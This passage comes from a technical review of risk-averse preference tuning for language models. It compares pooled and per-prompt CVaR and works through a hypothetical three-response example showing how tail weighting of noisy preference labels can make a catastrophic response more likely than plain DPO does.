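The sentiment gain is the largest but the least certain, because the runs vary so much. The toxicity gains are smaller and far more consistent. GPT-J, a larger model with 6 billion parameters, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 on the film reviews in a single run that covered 70 per cent of the training data.

The film-review gain on GPT-2 came with a small loss of fluency. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of real text, was 47.4 for RA-RLHF and 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the mean sentiment over 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76, but it also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

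The rise in the mean is a little surprising, since ordinary RLHF is the method that optimizes for the mean. GPT-J shows the same pattern, with an overall average of 1.24 for RA-RLHF and 1.01 for ordinary RLHF. One possible explanation is that RA-RLHF moves further from the reference policy. Both methods adjust β to hold the KL divergence near the same target, but RA-RLHF measures the divergence only on the responses it keeps. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to more aggressive changes. Some of the improvement on harsh prompts may therefore come from stronger training, and comparing the methods at equal divergence over all prompts would show how much.

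### Bad prompts and bad draws

When comparing policies, it matters whether CVaR is computed over all prompts pooled together or computed for each prompt and then averaged, because the two can give very different values, as in the earlier example. Suppose a failure scores −1, a success scores 0, and α = 0.1. One policy always fails on 10 per cent of prompts and never on the rest, while another fails 10 per cent of the time on every prompt.

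| | Always fails on 10% of prompts | Fails 10% of the time on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| CVaR over all responses pooled | −1 | −1 |
| Average of the per-prompt CVaRs | −0.1 | −1 |

Failures make up exactly the worst tenth of the pooled responses for both policies. Computed separately for each prompt, the CVaR of the policy that always fails on 10 per cent of prompts is −1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest, while the other policy's is −1 on every prompt.

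The right measure depends on the developer's goal. A user who asks one of the hopeless prompts gets a failure every time, and the average of per-prompt CVaRs barely reflects this. When failures are random, asking again usually works, as does filtering out bad answers and drawing new ones. A developer who cares most about people with hard questions should therefore look at the pooled tail, or at the worst prompts directly. The per-prompt tail suits a developer who wants each user to be able to rely on a single answer.

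Choosing between pooled and per-prompt CVaR also changes the best policy. Pooled CVaR uses one threshold for all prompts. If every possible response to an easy prompt scores above it, the best policy matches the reference policy on that prompt, and training acts only on the harder prompts. Per-prompt CVaR gives each prompt its own threshold, so training acts on the worst tenth of responses to each prompt, even where those responses are harmless. Pooling lets the adversary move weight between prompts as well as between responses to the same prompt, so pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the per-prompt CVaRs.

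Pooling has a further problem when rewards are learned from preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry model determines the rewards for each prompt's responses only up to a constant. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards moves a per-prompt threshold by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged. With pooling, it can move all of that prompt's responses into or out of the tail. Pooled CVaR therefore needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which preferences between responses to the same prompt cannot supply. Classifiers that rate every text on one scale, like those in RA-RLHF, provide such scores.

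RA-RLHF ranks 128 responses to 128 sampled prompts against one another and trains on the lowest-scoring ones, the pooled tail. In practice, these are largely responses to hard prompts. Before any further training, GPT-2's continuations average −2.59 on the harshest film-review prompts and −0.04 over all prompts, so a low score mostly reflects a hostile prompt. Selecting the lowest-scoring responses therefore resembles ordinary RLHF with extra training on hard prompts.

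Chaudhary and colleagues report a different quantity from the one they train on. Their −0.44 is the mean score of responses to hard prompts, those whose own text scores −2.5 or lower. A policy could raise that mean and still write a terrible continuation one time in fifty. They also plot the distribution of scores over all test prompts, which shifts upward, but they give no CVaR for the responses, either pooled or per prompt.

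### One policy for many risk levels

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, from September 2026, optimizes and measures the per-prompt tail. Its policy takes α as an input along with the prompt, so α need not be fixed before training. A user can ask the same model for stricter behaviour in a medical setting and looser behaviour in casual conversation.

In each step the policy writes 32 responses to each of 8 prompts, and each prompt is paired with a risk level α from 0.1 to 0.9. A small additional network predicts the threshold for that prompt and risk level. If more than a fraction α of the responses fall below the prediction, training lowers it, and if fewer do, training raises it. At α = 0.1 only about three of the 32 responses are in the tail, so each step gives a rough estimate. The risk level reaches the language model through a small set of extra parameters in its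 attention layers, about 1 per cent of the total, which worked better than writing the risk level into the prompt.

The method places the KL penalty inside the CVaR. It scores each response by r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), so a response can enter the tail because its reward is low or because the policy gives it a much higher probability than the reference does. The token-level variant of DPO described earlier counts only this drift from the reference as risk. The formula for π_t above keeps the penalty outside the CVaR, so it doesn't describe this method's optimum exactly.

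The main experiments use Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The evaluation measures the tail by drawing 64 responses to each test prompt and averaging the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction α. The next table shows the results at α = 0.2 and α = 0.8, values the conditioned policy was not trained on. Higher is better in every column. Safety scores come from a model that rates harmfulness, and sentiment is the classifier's probability that a review is positive.

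| Training method | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Separate RA-RLHF policy for each column's α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The first two rows, the more important ones here, compare the same algorithm at two risk levels. The stricter level raises the safety of the worst fifth of responses by almost 3 points and changes the broader average by 0.4. The standard deviation across five runs is only about 0.2, so this is good evidence that training on the low tail improves the low tail. It also suggests that RA-RLHF's pooled selection improves the per-prompt tail, at least on these prompts. The sentiment columns suggest a trade-off, since the worst fifth improves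 while the broader average drops from 0.89 to 0.79, but those scores vary by about 0.25 between runs, so the drop could be chance.

The risk-conditioned policy nearly matches policies trained separately for each risk level. When the paper's method trains at one fixed α, without conditioning, it beats RA-RLHF in most cases. The paper takes this as a sign that learning the threshold optimises CVaR better than ranking a batch and discarding part of it. But the comparison partly favours the newer method, because the evaluation scores both methods on the per-prompt tail. The paper describes RA-RLHF's objective as per-prompt too, but RA-RLHF's published algorithm ranks the whole batch together.

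The models that scored the policies in the table also supplied the training rewards, so a policy that learned to exploit a classifier's mistakes would still score well. As a check, the paper uses a separate language model to rate the safety of responses. On the safety task at α = 0.2, the separately trained RA-RLHF policy won 56 per cent of comparisons with the risk-conditioned one, while the untrained base model won none. These results support the claim that both methods improve safety, but a win rate over ordinary responses gives little information about the worst ones. The paper proposes having human raters score many responses to each prompt and averaging the lowest scores, but leaves that experiment to future work. It offers no rule for choosing α and notes that other fields that use CVaR have not agreed on one either.

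## A worked comparison on one prompt and three responses

The results of the experiments described so far are hard to compare because they use different models, datasets and measures. The hypothetical example below has one prompt and three possible responses, so it is small enough to solve exactly, and both methods can start from the same labels. Its figures are original calculations, not published results.

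### The labels and the policies they produce

Response A is good, B is nearly as good and C is catastrophic. The reference policy produces A 45 per cent of the time, B 45 per cent and C 10 per cent, and β is 1. Judges make many comparisons. Half are between A and B, and A wins 60 per cent of them. The other half are between B and C, and B wins 98 per cent of them.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60 per cent win rate means a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and a 98 per cent win rate means a gap of ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.892. If we set B's reward to 0, A's is 0.405 and C's is −3.892.

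Write m_AB for the margin of A over B and m_BC for the margin of B over C. With β = 1, a policy with these margins has probabilities in the proportions

π(A) : π(B) : π(C) = 0.45 · exp(m_AB) : 0.45 : 0.10 · exp(−m_BC).

Any two margins are possible, so the policy never has to fit one pair worse in order to fit the other better.

Plain DPO sets each margin equal to the reward gap. The probabilities of the three responses are then in the ratio 0.675 : 0.45 : 0.00204, and C's probability falls to 0.18 per cent.

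Outcome-tail aversion can use the same rewards. At α = 0.5, the best threshold in the formula from the previous section is A's reward, 0.405. Each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(−2d), where d is its distance below the threshold. The resulting proportions are 0.45 : 0.20 : 0.0000185, so C's probability is about 0.003 per cent. The objective has a second, lower peak at a threshold of 0, but a search that stopped there would still reduce C's probability to 0.005 per cent.

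Pair-tail weighting with CVaR at α = 0.5 sets both margins to 0.323, for reasons explained below. The probabilities of the three responses are then in the proportions 0.621 : 0.45 : 0.0724, so C has a probability of 6.3 per cent.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | Mean of the worst half of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% | −0.21 | −0.78 |
| Plain DPO | 59.9% | 39.9% | 0.18% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
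| Pair-tail weighting, α = 0.5 | 54.3% | 39.3% | 6.3% | −0.03 | −0.46 |
| Outcome-tail aversion, α = 0.5 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 0.003% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The policy trained on the worst-fitted comparisons writes the catastrophic response 35 times as often as the policy trained with plain DPO, which doesn't target a tail.

The last row makes outcome-tail aversion look slightly better than it is. At this α, no response scores above the threshold, so the policy is exactly the one that plain DPO would give with a weaker KL penalty, β = 0.5. The two methods differ when α is smaller. At α = 0.1 the best threshold is 0, so A and B return to 50 per cent each and C falls to almost zero. Plain DPO can't produce this result at any β, because lowering β also favours A over B.

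### How contrary labels fill the tail

A beats B in 30 per cent of all comparisons in the data, and B beats A in 20 per cent. B beats C in 49 per cent, and C beats B in 1 per cent. Labels that go against the majority therefore make up 21 per cent of the data.

When both margins are positive, every contrary label has a loss above 0.69 and every majority label has a loss below 0.69. At α = 0.5, the tail therefore includes all the contrary labels, which have a share of 0.21, and majority labels make up only the remaining 0.29.

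The reweighting form of CVaR turns the rest into a game in which an adversary chooses which labels fill the tail and the model chooses the margins. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* analyses such games when the loss is the negative log probability given to what happens. The adversary's best choice is the mix of outcomes with the highest entropy, which is the mix where the best predictor's average loss is highest. The model's best choice is to predict the frequencies in that mix. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) extends the result to predictions that depend on an input, which here is the pair of responses.

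Labels are hardest to predict when each pair is close to an even split, so the adversary divides its 0.29 of majority labels between the pairs in proportion to their contrary labels. The A-B pair, with 0.20 of contrary labels, gets about 0.276, and the B-C pair, with 0.01, gets about 0.014. The majority response then wins 58 per cent of the selected labels in both pairs. The model does best by predicting 58 per cent for both, which means a margin of ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.323.

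This is a saddle point because neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The model's average loss against the adversary's mix is 0.680, and any other margins would raise it. When the margins all equal 0.323, every contrary label has a loss of 0.868 and every majority label has a loss of 0.545, so the adversary gets the same average whichever majority labels it picks.

The result treats the two pairs very differently from how the judges did. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a formula that shows where the margins go. If a share q of labels favours one response, and training gives weight g⁺ to those labels and g⁻ to the opposite ones, the best margin is

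log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g⁺ / g⁻).

In the B-C pair, each contrary label has a weight of 2, while the majority labels have an average weight of 0.056. One label in favour of the catastrophic response therefore counts as much as 35 labels against it. This lowers the margin by 3.57, from 3.89 to 0.32. In the A-B pair, the weights are 2 and 1.84, so the margin drops by only 0.08. The weighting therefore flattens the margin most for the pair on which judges agreed most. The paper uses the formula for the opposite purpose, to find weights that cancel the effect of wrong labels.

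Smoother weighting rules also shrink margins. With the focal weight at γ = 1, g⁺ / g⁻ equals exp(−m), so the best margin is half the reward gap. The KL weights at τ = 1 give the same margin. Both rules leave C at 1.4 per cent, which is lower than under CVaR but almost eight times the figure under plain DPO.

A contrary share of 21 per cent is not unusual. *PORT* (2026), a paper on noise in preference training, cites earlier estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of the annotations in common datasets are wrong. Disagreement between people adds to this, and people also change their own answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They chose the same side 58.6 per cent of the time when they had first called a response slightly better, and 73.9 per cent of the time when they had called it much better. The sample is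 small, but it suggests that near ties like A and B produce many contrary labels and that clearer preferences produce fewer.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem in an ordinary classifier, a small neural network trained to predict reoffending. The researchers trained it using CVaR over the training examples and a related worst-case loss. Both methods did worse than average-loss training and were unstable. After the researchers removed 1,000 high-loss examples from the 5,049 in the training set, both methods worked well. Flipping 20 per cent of the remaining labels hardly affected average-loss training but made the worst-case methods perform much worse.

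Their remedy sets aside a chosen fraction of the highest-loss examples and averages the worst of the remaining losses. In the three-response example, setting aside 21 per cent would remove every contrary label once the margins were positive. Both margins would then grow without limit, and the policy would end up always writing A. This would eliminate C, but only by treating the 40 per cent of judgments that favoured B over A as mistakes.

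### A narrower tail makes the catastrophe more likely

One might expect a smaller α to be the more cautious choice. Under pair-tail weighting it has the opposite effect here.

| CVaR level α | C under pair-tail weighting | C under outcome-tail aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 0.8 | 0.31% | 0.064% |
| 0.6 | 0.98% | 0.011% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.42 | 10% | 0.0006% |

At α = 0.42, the tail is just large enough to hold every contrary label and one matching majority label for each. The adversary can therefore split both pairs evenly, which makes the model's best margin zero on each. The best policy is then the reference policy, with C at 10 per cent. Every smaller α gives the same result, because the adversary can choose a smaller mix that is also evenly split. At all these levels, training starts at the optimum and leaves the policy unchanged.

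As α rises above 0.42, more majority labels fit in the tail. Both margins grow together until α reaches 0.525, when the A-B margin reaches its full value of 0.405 and all the A-B labels are in the tail. Beyond that point, every label added to the tail ranks B above C, so most of the evidence against C enters training only when the tail already holds more than half of the labels.

### Averaging over pairs instead of single labels

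One could object that this comparison treats disagreement among judges as bad performance. Perhaps the tail should consist of pairs, each scored by its expected loss over all the judges who might label it.

That version avoids flattening but creates another problem, because the A-B pair alone determines the lowest CVaR the model can reach. The expected loss on the A-B pair cannot fall below 0.673, a value the model reaches at a margin of 0.405. The expected loss on the B-C pair can fall as low as 0.098. Each pair makes up half the data, so CVaR at α = 0.5 is the higher of the two expected losses, and its lowest possible value is 0.673.

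The B-C pair then has no effect as long as its expected loss stays at or below 0.673, which holds for any margin from about 0.04 to about 34. C has a probability of about 8 per cent at the lower end and almost zero at the upper end, but all these policies are equally good under the objective.

Training in small steps would tend to finish near the dangerous end. Both pairs start with a loss of 0.693. Whenever the B-C loss drops below the A-B loss, the B-C pair loses all its weight and training returns to A-B, the near tie. The two losses therefore fall together until the A-B loss reaches its floor, which leaves the B-C margin close to 0.04. With any α above 0.5, both pairs keep some weight and the best policy is the same as plain DPO's.

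A better repair is to subtract from each pair's expected loss the lowest value that loss could reach. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show why this matters with an example. A learner must choose a single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, for two sources of data. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. On the worse source for each estimate, 0.6 has a slightly lower expected squared error than 0.3 (0.26 against 0.29), but most of that error is unavoidable noise. Compared with the better of the two estimates for each source, 0.6 has up to 0.21 more error, while 0.3 has at most 0.03 more.

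*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes the same point about groups whose records contain different tests. A group with fewer tests has less information to predict from, so its higher loss doesn't necessarily mean the model serves it badly.

For the three responses, the subtraction puts the pairs in a more sensible order. At the reference policy, the A-B pair is 0.02 above its lowest possible loss and the B-C pair is 0.60 above. Training would therefore concentrate on the B-C pair first and stop when both excesses were zero. This gives the plain DPO policy, with C at 0.18 per cent, so the subtraction undoes the harm but adds no further protection against C.

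Using excess loss also requires information that preference datasets often lack. With one label for each pair, a developer can't tell an unavoidable loss from one that more training would remove. Excess loss isn't always the better criterion, either. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case in which minimizing the ordinary worst-case loss gives what is arguably the fairer compromise.

### Easy to rank and dangerous to write

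The B-C pair contains the only direct evidence that C is catastrophic. Because C is so much worse than B, judges nearly always agree and the model can easily predict their labels, so the pair has low misfit despite its high severity. The A-B pair has high misfit but almost no severity, since either answer is acceptable.

This follows from how labels arise in the Bradley-Terry model, where a well-trained model has lower loss on pairs with larger reward gaps. Sorting pairs by loss therefore tends to put the comparisons with the largest gaps last. The exception is a comparison between two catastrophic responses of similar quality, which would be hard to rank. But its labels would only indicate which response is worse, and a policy could satisfy them while still writing both.

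Real annotations offer some support for the link between preference strength and agreement among annotators. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators rate how strongly they prefer one response, to test whether strong preferences from some annotators predict the choice of another whose rating is held back. It concludes that the strength ratings are informative. The test can't show whether a strong rating reflects a large difference in quality or just less noise in the judgments.

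*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* uses two pairs to illustrate the difference between misfit and severity. The paper covers route planning and similar tasks, where a program can calculate the reward of every solution. In one pair the rewards differ by 10, and the model gives the better solution a 50 per cent chance of winning, which produces a loss of 0.69. In the other the rewards differ by only 0.01, and the model gives the better solution an 8 per cent chance, which produces a loss of 2.58. Standard preference training updates the model nearly twice as strongly on the trivial pair, and CVaR at α = 0.5 over the two would ignore the important one.

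The trivial pair in that illustration has a high loss because the model is wrong about it, and training could correct the error. In the three-response example, the loss on the near tie comes from disagreement and never goes away. This is a more serious problem because the near tie can stay in the tail throughout training.

Some published methods deliberately reduce the influence of easy pairs. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a separate reward model to estimate the gap in each pair. It strengthens the training signal for pairs with small gaps and shrinks the target gap for pairs with large ones, to prevent overconfidence. This is sensible if the reward model exaggerates large gaps, but if the gap is real, shrinking it can make the worse response much more likely. In the example, halving the B-C gap and leaving the A-B gap alone would raise the probability of C from 0.18 to 1.3 per cent.

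### What the result depends on

Only some of the numbers in the example affect the result, and the others were chosen for convenience. The table changes one feature at a time and keeps CVaR at α = 0.5 over single labels.

| Change to the example | C under plain DPO | C under pair-tail weighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 6.3% |
| A beats B 98% of the time | 0.009% | 0.037% |
| Only 1% of comparisons involve C | 0.18% | 10% |
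| Reference policy writes C 0.1% of the time | 0.0016% | 0.061% |
| β = 0.1 | practically 0 | 0.034% |

Most of the policy's failure to avoid C comes from the judges' disagreement about A and B. When judges agree on both pairs, contrary labels make up only 2 per cent of the data, and the policy learns to avoid C almost as it should.

The result also depends on the share of comparisons that involve C. An even split is a high estimate, since a dataset of ordinary requests may contain few catastrophic responses. If only 1 per cent of comparisons involve C, contrary labels make up 40 per cent of the data, nearly all from the near tie. Pair-tail weighting then leaves the reference policy unchanged for every α up to 0.79. Plain DPO still reaches 0.18 per cent, provided there is enough data to estimate the win rates.

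The result depends little on C's starting probability. If C starts out a hundred times rarer, both figures fall by a similar factor, and pair-tail weighting still leaves C about 37 times as likely as plain DPO does.

β affects the size of the numbers but not their order. A small β turns a small margin into a large change in probability, and developers often use small values. Liu and colleagues trained one of their models with β = 0.01. At that setting, a margin of 0.323 would reduce C's probability to almost zero, so the 6.3 per cent in the example depends on β being as large as 1. When α is 0.42 or less, the margins are zero, so C stays at 10 per cent whatever β is.

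## When reweighting the pairs leaves the learned policy unchanged

In the worked example, extra weight on badly fitted labels made the policy worse. But several theoretical results give conditions under which even extreme weights don't change the final policy, though real preference tuning only partly meets them.

### Weights that ignore the label

Take one comparison between responses y₁ and y₂, and let q be the share of judges who prefer y₁. If m is the policy's margin in favour of y₁, the expected pair loss is

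−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ σ(m)).

H(q) is the entropy of the labels, the part of the loss that no model can remove. The KL term measures how far the policy's predicted share, σ(m), is from the true share. It is never negative, and it is zero only when m = log(q/(1 − q)), the true reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose each comparison has a positive weight w that does not depend on which response the label favours. The training objective is then a sum of terms w · [H(q) + KL(q ‖ σ(m))]. Suppose also that the preferences are realisable, meaning that some available policy has the right margin, σ(m) = q, on every comparison. That policy minimises every term, so it minimises the sum whatever the weights are. Any policy with a wrong margin on some comparison has a higher loss.

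In the three-response example, multiplying the weight of every B-C label by 100 leaves the best margin at 3.89 and the probability of the catastrophic response at 0.18 per cent. This is true even if the developer chose the factor of 100 because C is so severe. The weights only change how quickly training reaches the optimum.

Because the same policy is best under every mix of comparisons, it is also best against an adversary who chooses the mix. But if the adversary can give a comparison zero weight, other policies may do equally well. This happened with CVaR over whole pairs, where any B-C margin from about 0.04 to about 34 was equally good.

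The result fails when the policy has too little capacity to fit every comparison, because the weights then determine which ones it fits best. It also fails when the weights depend on the label, as they usually do in pair-tail weighting. This dependence is why CVaR flattened the margins in the worked example.

Weights that favour well-fitted labels have the opposite effect. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, Dr. DPO, which aims to reduce the influence of pairs that conflict with the policy's current ranking. It weights each pair in proportion to p^(1/T), where p is the model's probability for the recorded label and T is a fixed temperature. If T is above 1, each margin settles at the true reward gap divided by 1 − 1/T, by the previous section's formula for the best margin. At T = 2 every margin doubles,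 and C's probability falls to about 0.003 per cent. At T = 1 or below, the margins grow without limit.

Robust versions of DPO therefore differ in what the adversary can change. An adversary who changes only how often each prompt occurs gives both possible labels the same weight, so the best policy stays the same if preferences are realisable. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* addresses this kind of shift. *TPO* (2026) also lets an adversary perturb the label while the two responses stay fixed, which changes the target. For a pair with a single label, ordinary DPO pushes the margin towards infinity, whereas the label-robust loss has a finite best margin.

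### Four places to put risk in a preference game

Horwitz and colleagues extend this analysis to a setting without a reward score. They build on Nash learning from human feedback, which uses a preference model that gives the probability of one response beating another. The policy plays a game against an opponent that also writes responses. Each player tries to write the response that wins, and each pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy. At equilibrium both players use the same policy:

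π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(W(y)/β) / Z,

where W(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from π. This is the earlier formula for the best policy with a win rate in place of the reward. Training reaches it by sampling pairs of responses y and y′ and minimising the squared error

[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) − (W(y) − W(y′))/β]².

This objective contains several averages, and a risk measure such as CVaR can replace any of them.

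| Where risk enters | Average that the risk measure replaces | Equilibrium for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | loss over prompts | unchanged |
| Sampled response pairs | squared error over pairs | unchanged |
| Groups, such as annotators | preference probability over groups | moves |
| Opponents | win rate over rival responses | moves |

The paper's appendix derives the two unchanged cases from the gradient of the loss. Write θ for the vector of logits, the unnormalised log probabilities of the responses. For a single prompt, the gradient is

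2Σ · (θ − θ_ref − W/β).

The matrix Σ depends only on how often each pair of responses appears in training. At equilibrium the bracket is zero, apart from a constant added to every logit, which doesn't affect the policy. Risk over sampled pairs changes Σ and so the path of training, but the gradient is still zero at the same policy. Risk over prompts changes how much weight each prompt gets in training, but not the equilibrium for any prompt.

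CVaR over pairs also works better with this loss than with DPO's. Every squared error is zero at equilibrium, so no pair has an unavoidable loss that keeps it in the tail. The CVaR of non-negative errors is zero only if every error is zero, so CVaR can't leave a pair partly fitted, the way it did with the B-C pair. This depends on comparing the policy with preference probabilities, because a single yes-or-no label would reintroduce the noise.

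The appendix assumes that the probability of every response can change separately, and the sampled pairs must link all the responses together. Language models share parameters between prompts, so training on one prompt can affect the fit on another.

Applying a risk measure across groups or opponents changes W itself. Suppose one response beats half of its opponents with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, while a second response beats all of them with probability 0.55. The first has the higher average, 0.6. Under CVaR at α = 0.5 over opponents, the first response's score drops to 0.3 and the second's stays at 0.55. If β is 0.1, the reference policy produces both responses equally often and the opponents stay fixed, the first response goes from 1.6 times as likely as the second to about one-twelfth as likely. A risk measure over annotators works the same way, with groups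 of judges instead of opponents, and penalises responses that some groups strongly dislike.

Both versions give each response a pessimistic score, then take an ordinary average of those scores over the policy's own responses. A rare terrible response still counts only in proportion to its probability, so neither version is outcome-tail aversion as defined here.

Adding risk to a game could make it much harder to solve, because the two players' risk-adjusted payoffs no longer sum to a constant. Horwitz and colleagues prove that a single policy can still find the equilibrium by playing against itself. The proof uses the fact that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to CVaR. They guarantee convergence when risk distorts the payoffs by a limited amount relative to β. They also correct the bias in estimating some risk measures from few samples. In a small simulated game with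 15 samples per step, the correction cut the remaining squared error to about a fiftieth.

### What happened when risk moved the equilibrium

The experiments mainly test risk over opponents. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B (about 2 billion parameters) for ten passes over PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses labeled for helpfulness and harm. The risk-trained versions sampled eight opponents for each response, so CVaR at α = 0.25 averages the two lowest of the eight win probabilities. The alternative, entropic risk, uses all eight but gives more weight to low values. At its stronger setting, τ = 10, a response that is equally likely to face an opponent it beats with probability 0.9 or one it beats with probability 0.3 scores 0.37, compared with a mean of 0.6.

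Each trained policy then wrote four responses to each test prompt. These were compared with responses from three other chat models and from the starting model at five sampling temperatures, for eight opponents in total. A response won only if a judge model preferred it and a separate cost model rated it safer. The test prompts came in four sets: random prompts, prompts where the preference and safety labels conflict, the most severe unsafe prompts, and the mildest unsafe prompts.

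The main tail measure is again CVaR at 0.25, but now over prompts. It is the average win rate on the quarter of prompts where the policy wins least often. The table shows the change in percentage points from the best risk-neutral baseline.

| Risk over opponents in training | Random | Conflict | Most severe | Mildest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, τ = 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
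| Entropic, τ = 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 | +0.3 |

Only the strong entropic setting helps on all four sets. On the worst eighth of random prompts, it raises the win rate from 27.1 to 37.1 per cent, though with stated uncertainties of around 10 points. CVaR at 0.125 does little, perhaps because each score then depends on only one of eight opponents.

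The comparison is also confounded because the neutral policy in the table trained with one sampled opponent per response, while the risk-trained policies used eight. Horwitz and colleagues also trained neutral policies with eight opponents, and on random prompts their spread of win rates was largely indistinguishable from that of the risk-trained policies. Some of the 6-point gain on random prompts therefore probably comes from the extra opponents. The evidence for risk training is stronger on the most severe prompts, where the risk-trained policies kept an advantage over the eight-opponent neutral ones. However, the risk-trained policies also drifted slightly further from the starting model, which could account for part of that advantage.

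The paper concludes that risk aversion improves the tail without significantly reducing average performance. The average preference win rates support the claim about average performance. But the tail consists of prompts on which the policy rarely wins, and a win rate doesn't measure how harmful a losing response is.

### When only the ranking matters

Two older papers examine whether reweighting helps ordinary supervised classifiers. Neither uses preference data, but much of the mathematics also applies to DPO, because DPO's pair loss is the logistic loss of a classifier that predicts which response was preferred.

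In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) first consider the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. They prove that the worst-case error rate under adversarial reweighting ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate. Every mistake has the same loss, so the adversary can do no better than to raise the probability of every mistake by the same factor. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on how many mistakes the classifier makes.

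With CVaR at α = 0.2, for example, an error rate of 5 per cent becomes a worst-case error rate of 25 per cent, and 8 per cent becomes 40 per cent. Any error rate of 20 per cent or more becomes 100 per cent, so the worst-case measure can't distinguish between classifiers at or above that level. In the three-response example, 21 per cent of labels go against the majority, so even a perfect ranking would have a worst-case error rate of 100 per cent. A developer who chooses training settings by worst-case ranking accuracy will therefore choose the same settings as they would by average accuracy, or be unable to choose.

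Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result for the smoother losses used in training. They assume unlimited data, a classifier that can represent any function, and an adversary limited by a smooth divergence such as KL. Adversarial training on the logistic loss and similar losses then has a solution that predicts the same class as the best ordinary classifier. For preferences, this means the policy's margins have the right sign.

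But a language model samples responses, so the size of a margin affects how often it writes the worse one. With KL weights at τ = 1, both margins in the three-response example were half as large as under plain DPO. The ranking stayed A, B, C, as the theorem requires, but the probability of C rose almost eightfold. Hu and colleagues' result explains why reweighting may leave ranking accuracy unchanged, but it doesn't show that the policy is unchanged.

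The third result holds for limited data and any differentiable model with a single numerical output. Wherever adversarial training converges, ordinary training on a steeper loss could also converge. At that point, the adversary's weight on each example is a non-decreasing function of that example's loss. Multiplying the slope of the original loss by this function gives the slope of the steeper loss.

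The KL weights at τ = 1 make the total push on each pair proportional to e^(−m), which is the size of the slope of the exponential loss e^(−m). Training with these weights therefore amounts to replacing DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one.

The steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers. At a margin of −5, the slope for a mislabelled pair has a magnitude of about 1 under the logistic loss and 148 under the exponential loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good, because it adds this sensitivity without making the error rate robust. Their remedy restricts the adversary to shifts with a known structure. They see a better case for the steeper loss in regression, where training and testing use the same loss. Preference tuning falls somewhere between classification and regression, since margin sizes matter but wrong labels are common.

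### Training until every label fits

With one label per comparison, q is either 0 or 1 and the best margin is infinite. The invariance proof then no longer gives a finite policy, so the outcome depends on which policy training approaches as the losses shrink. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study this for supervised models with more parameters than training examples in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss. Generalised reweighting is any procedure that repeatedly assigns weights to the examples, which may change during training, and reduces the weighted loss.

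The simplest result concerns a linear model with squared loss. If the input vectors are linearly independent and training reaches zero error, the final parameters depend on the inputs, the targets and the starting point, but not on the weights given to the examples. Each training step adds multiples of the input vectors to the parameters, so the total change from the starting point is a combination of those vectors, and only one such combination fits all the targets.

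For example, suppose a model's parameters start at (0, 0, 0) and it must output 1 for the input (1, 0, 1) and 0 for the input (0, 1, 1). Infinitely many settings of the parameters do this, including (1, 0, 0). But training that reaches zero error always ends at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), even if one example has a thousand times the weight of the other. Zhai and colleagues confirmed the pattern on six images of handwritten digits, where ordinary training and two reweighting methods converged to the same parameters.

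The result extends to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. As the width grows, the difference between the outputs of the weighted and unweighted networks shrinks to zero, provided that each training example's weight settles at a positive value. Penalizing movement away from the starting parameters lets the weighting make a difference only if the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. If the training error still falls below a small number ε, the two networks' outputs differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

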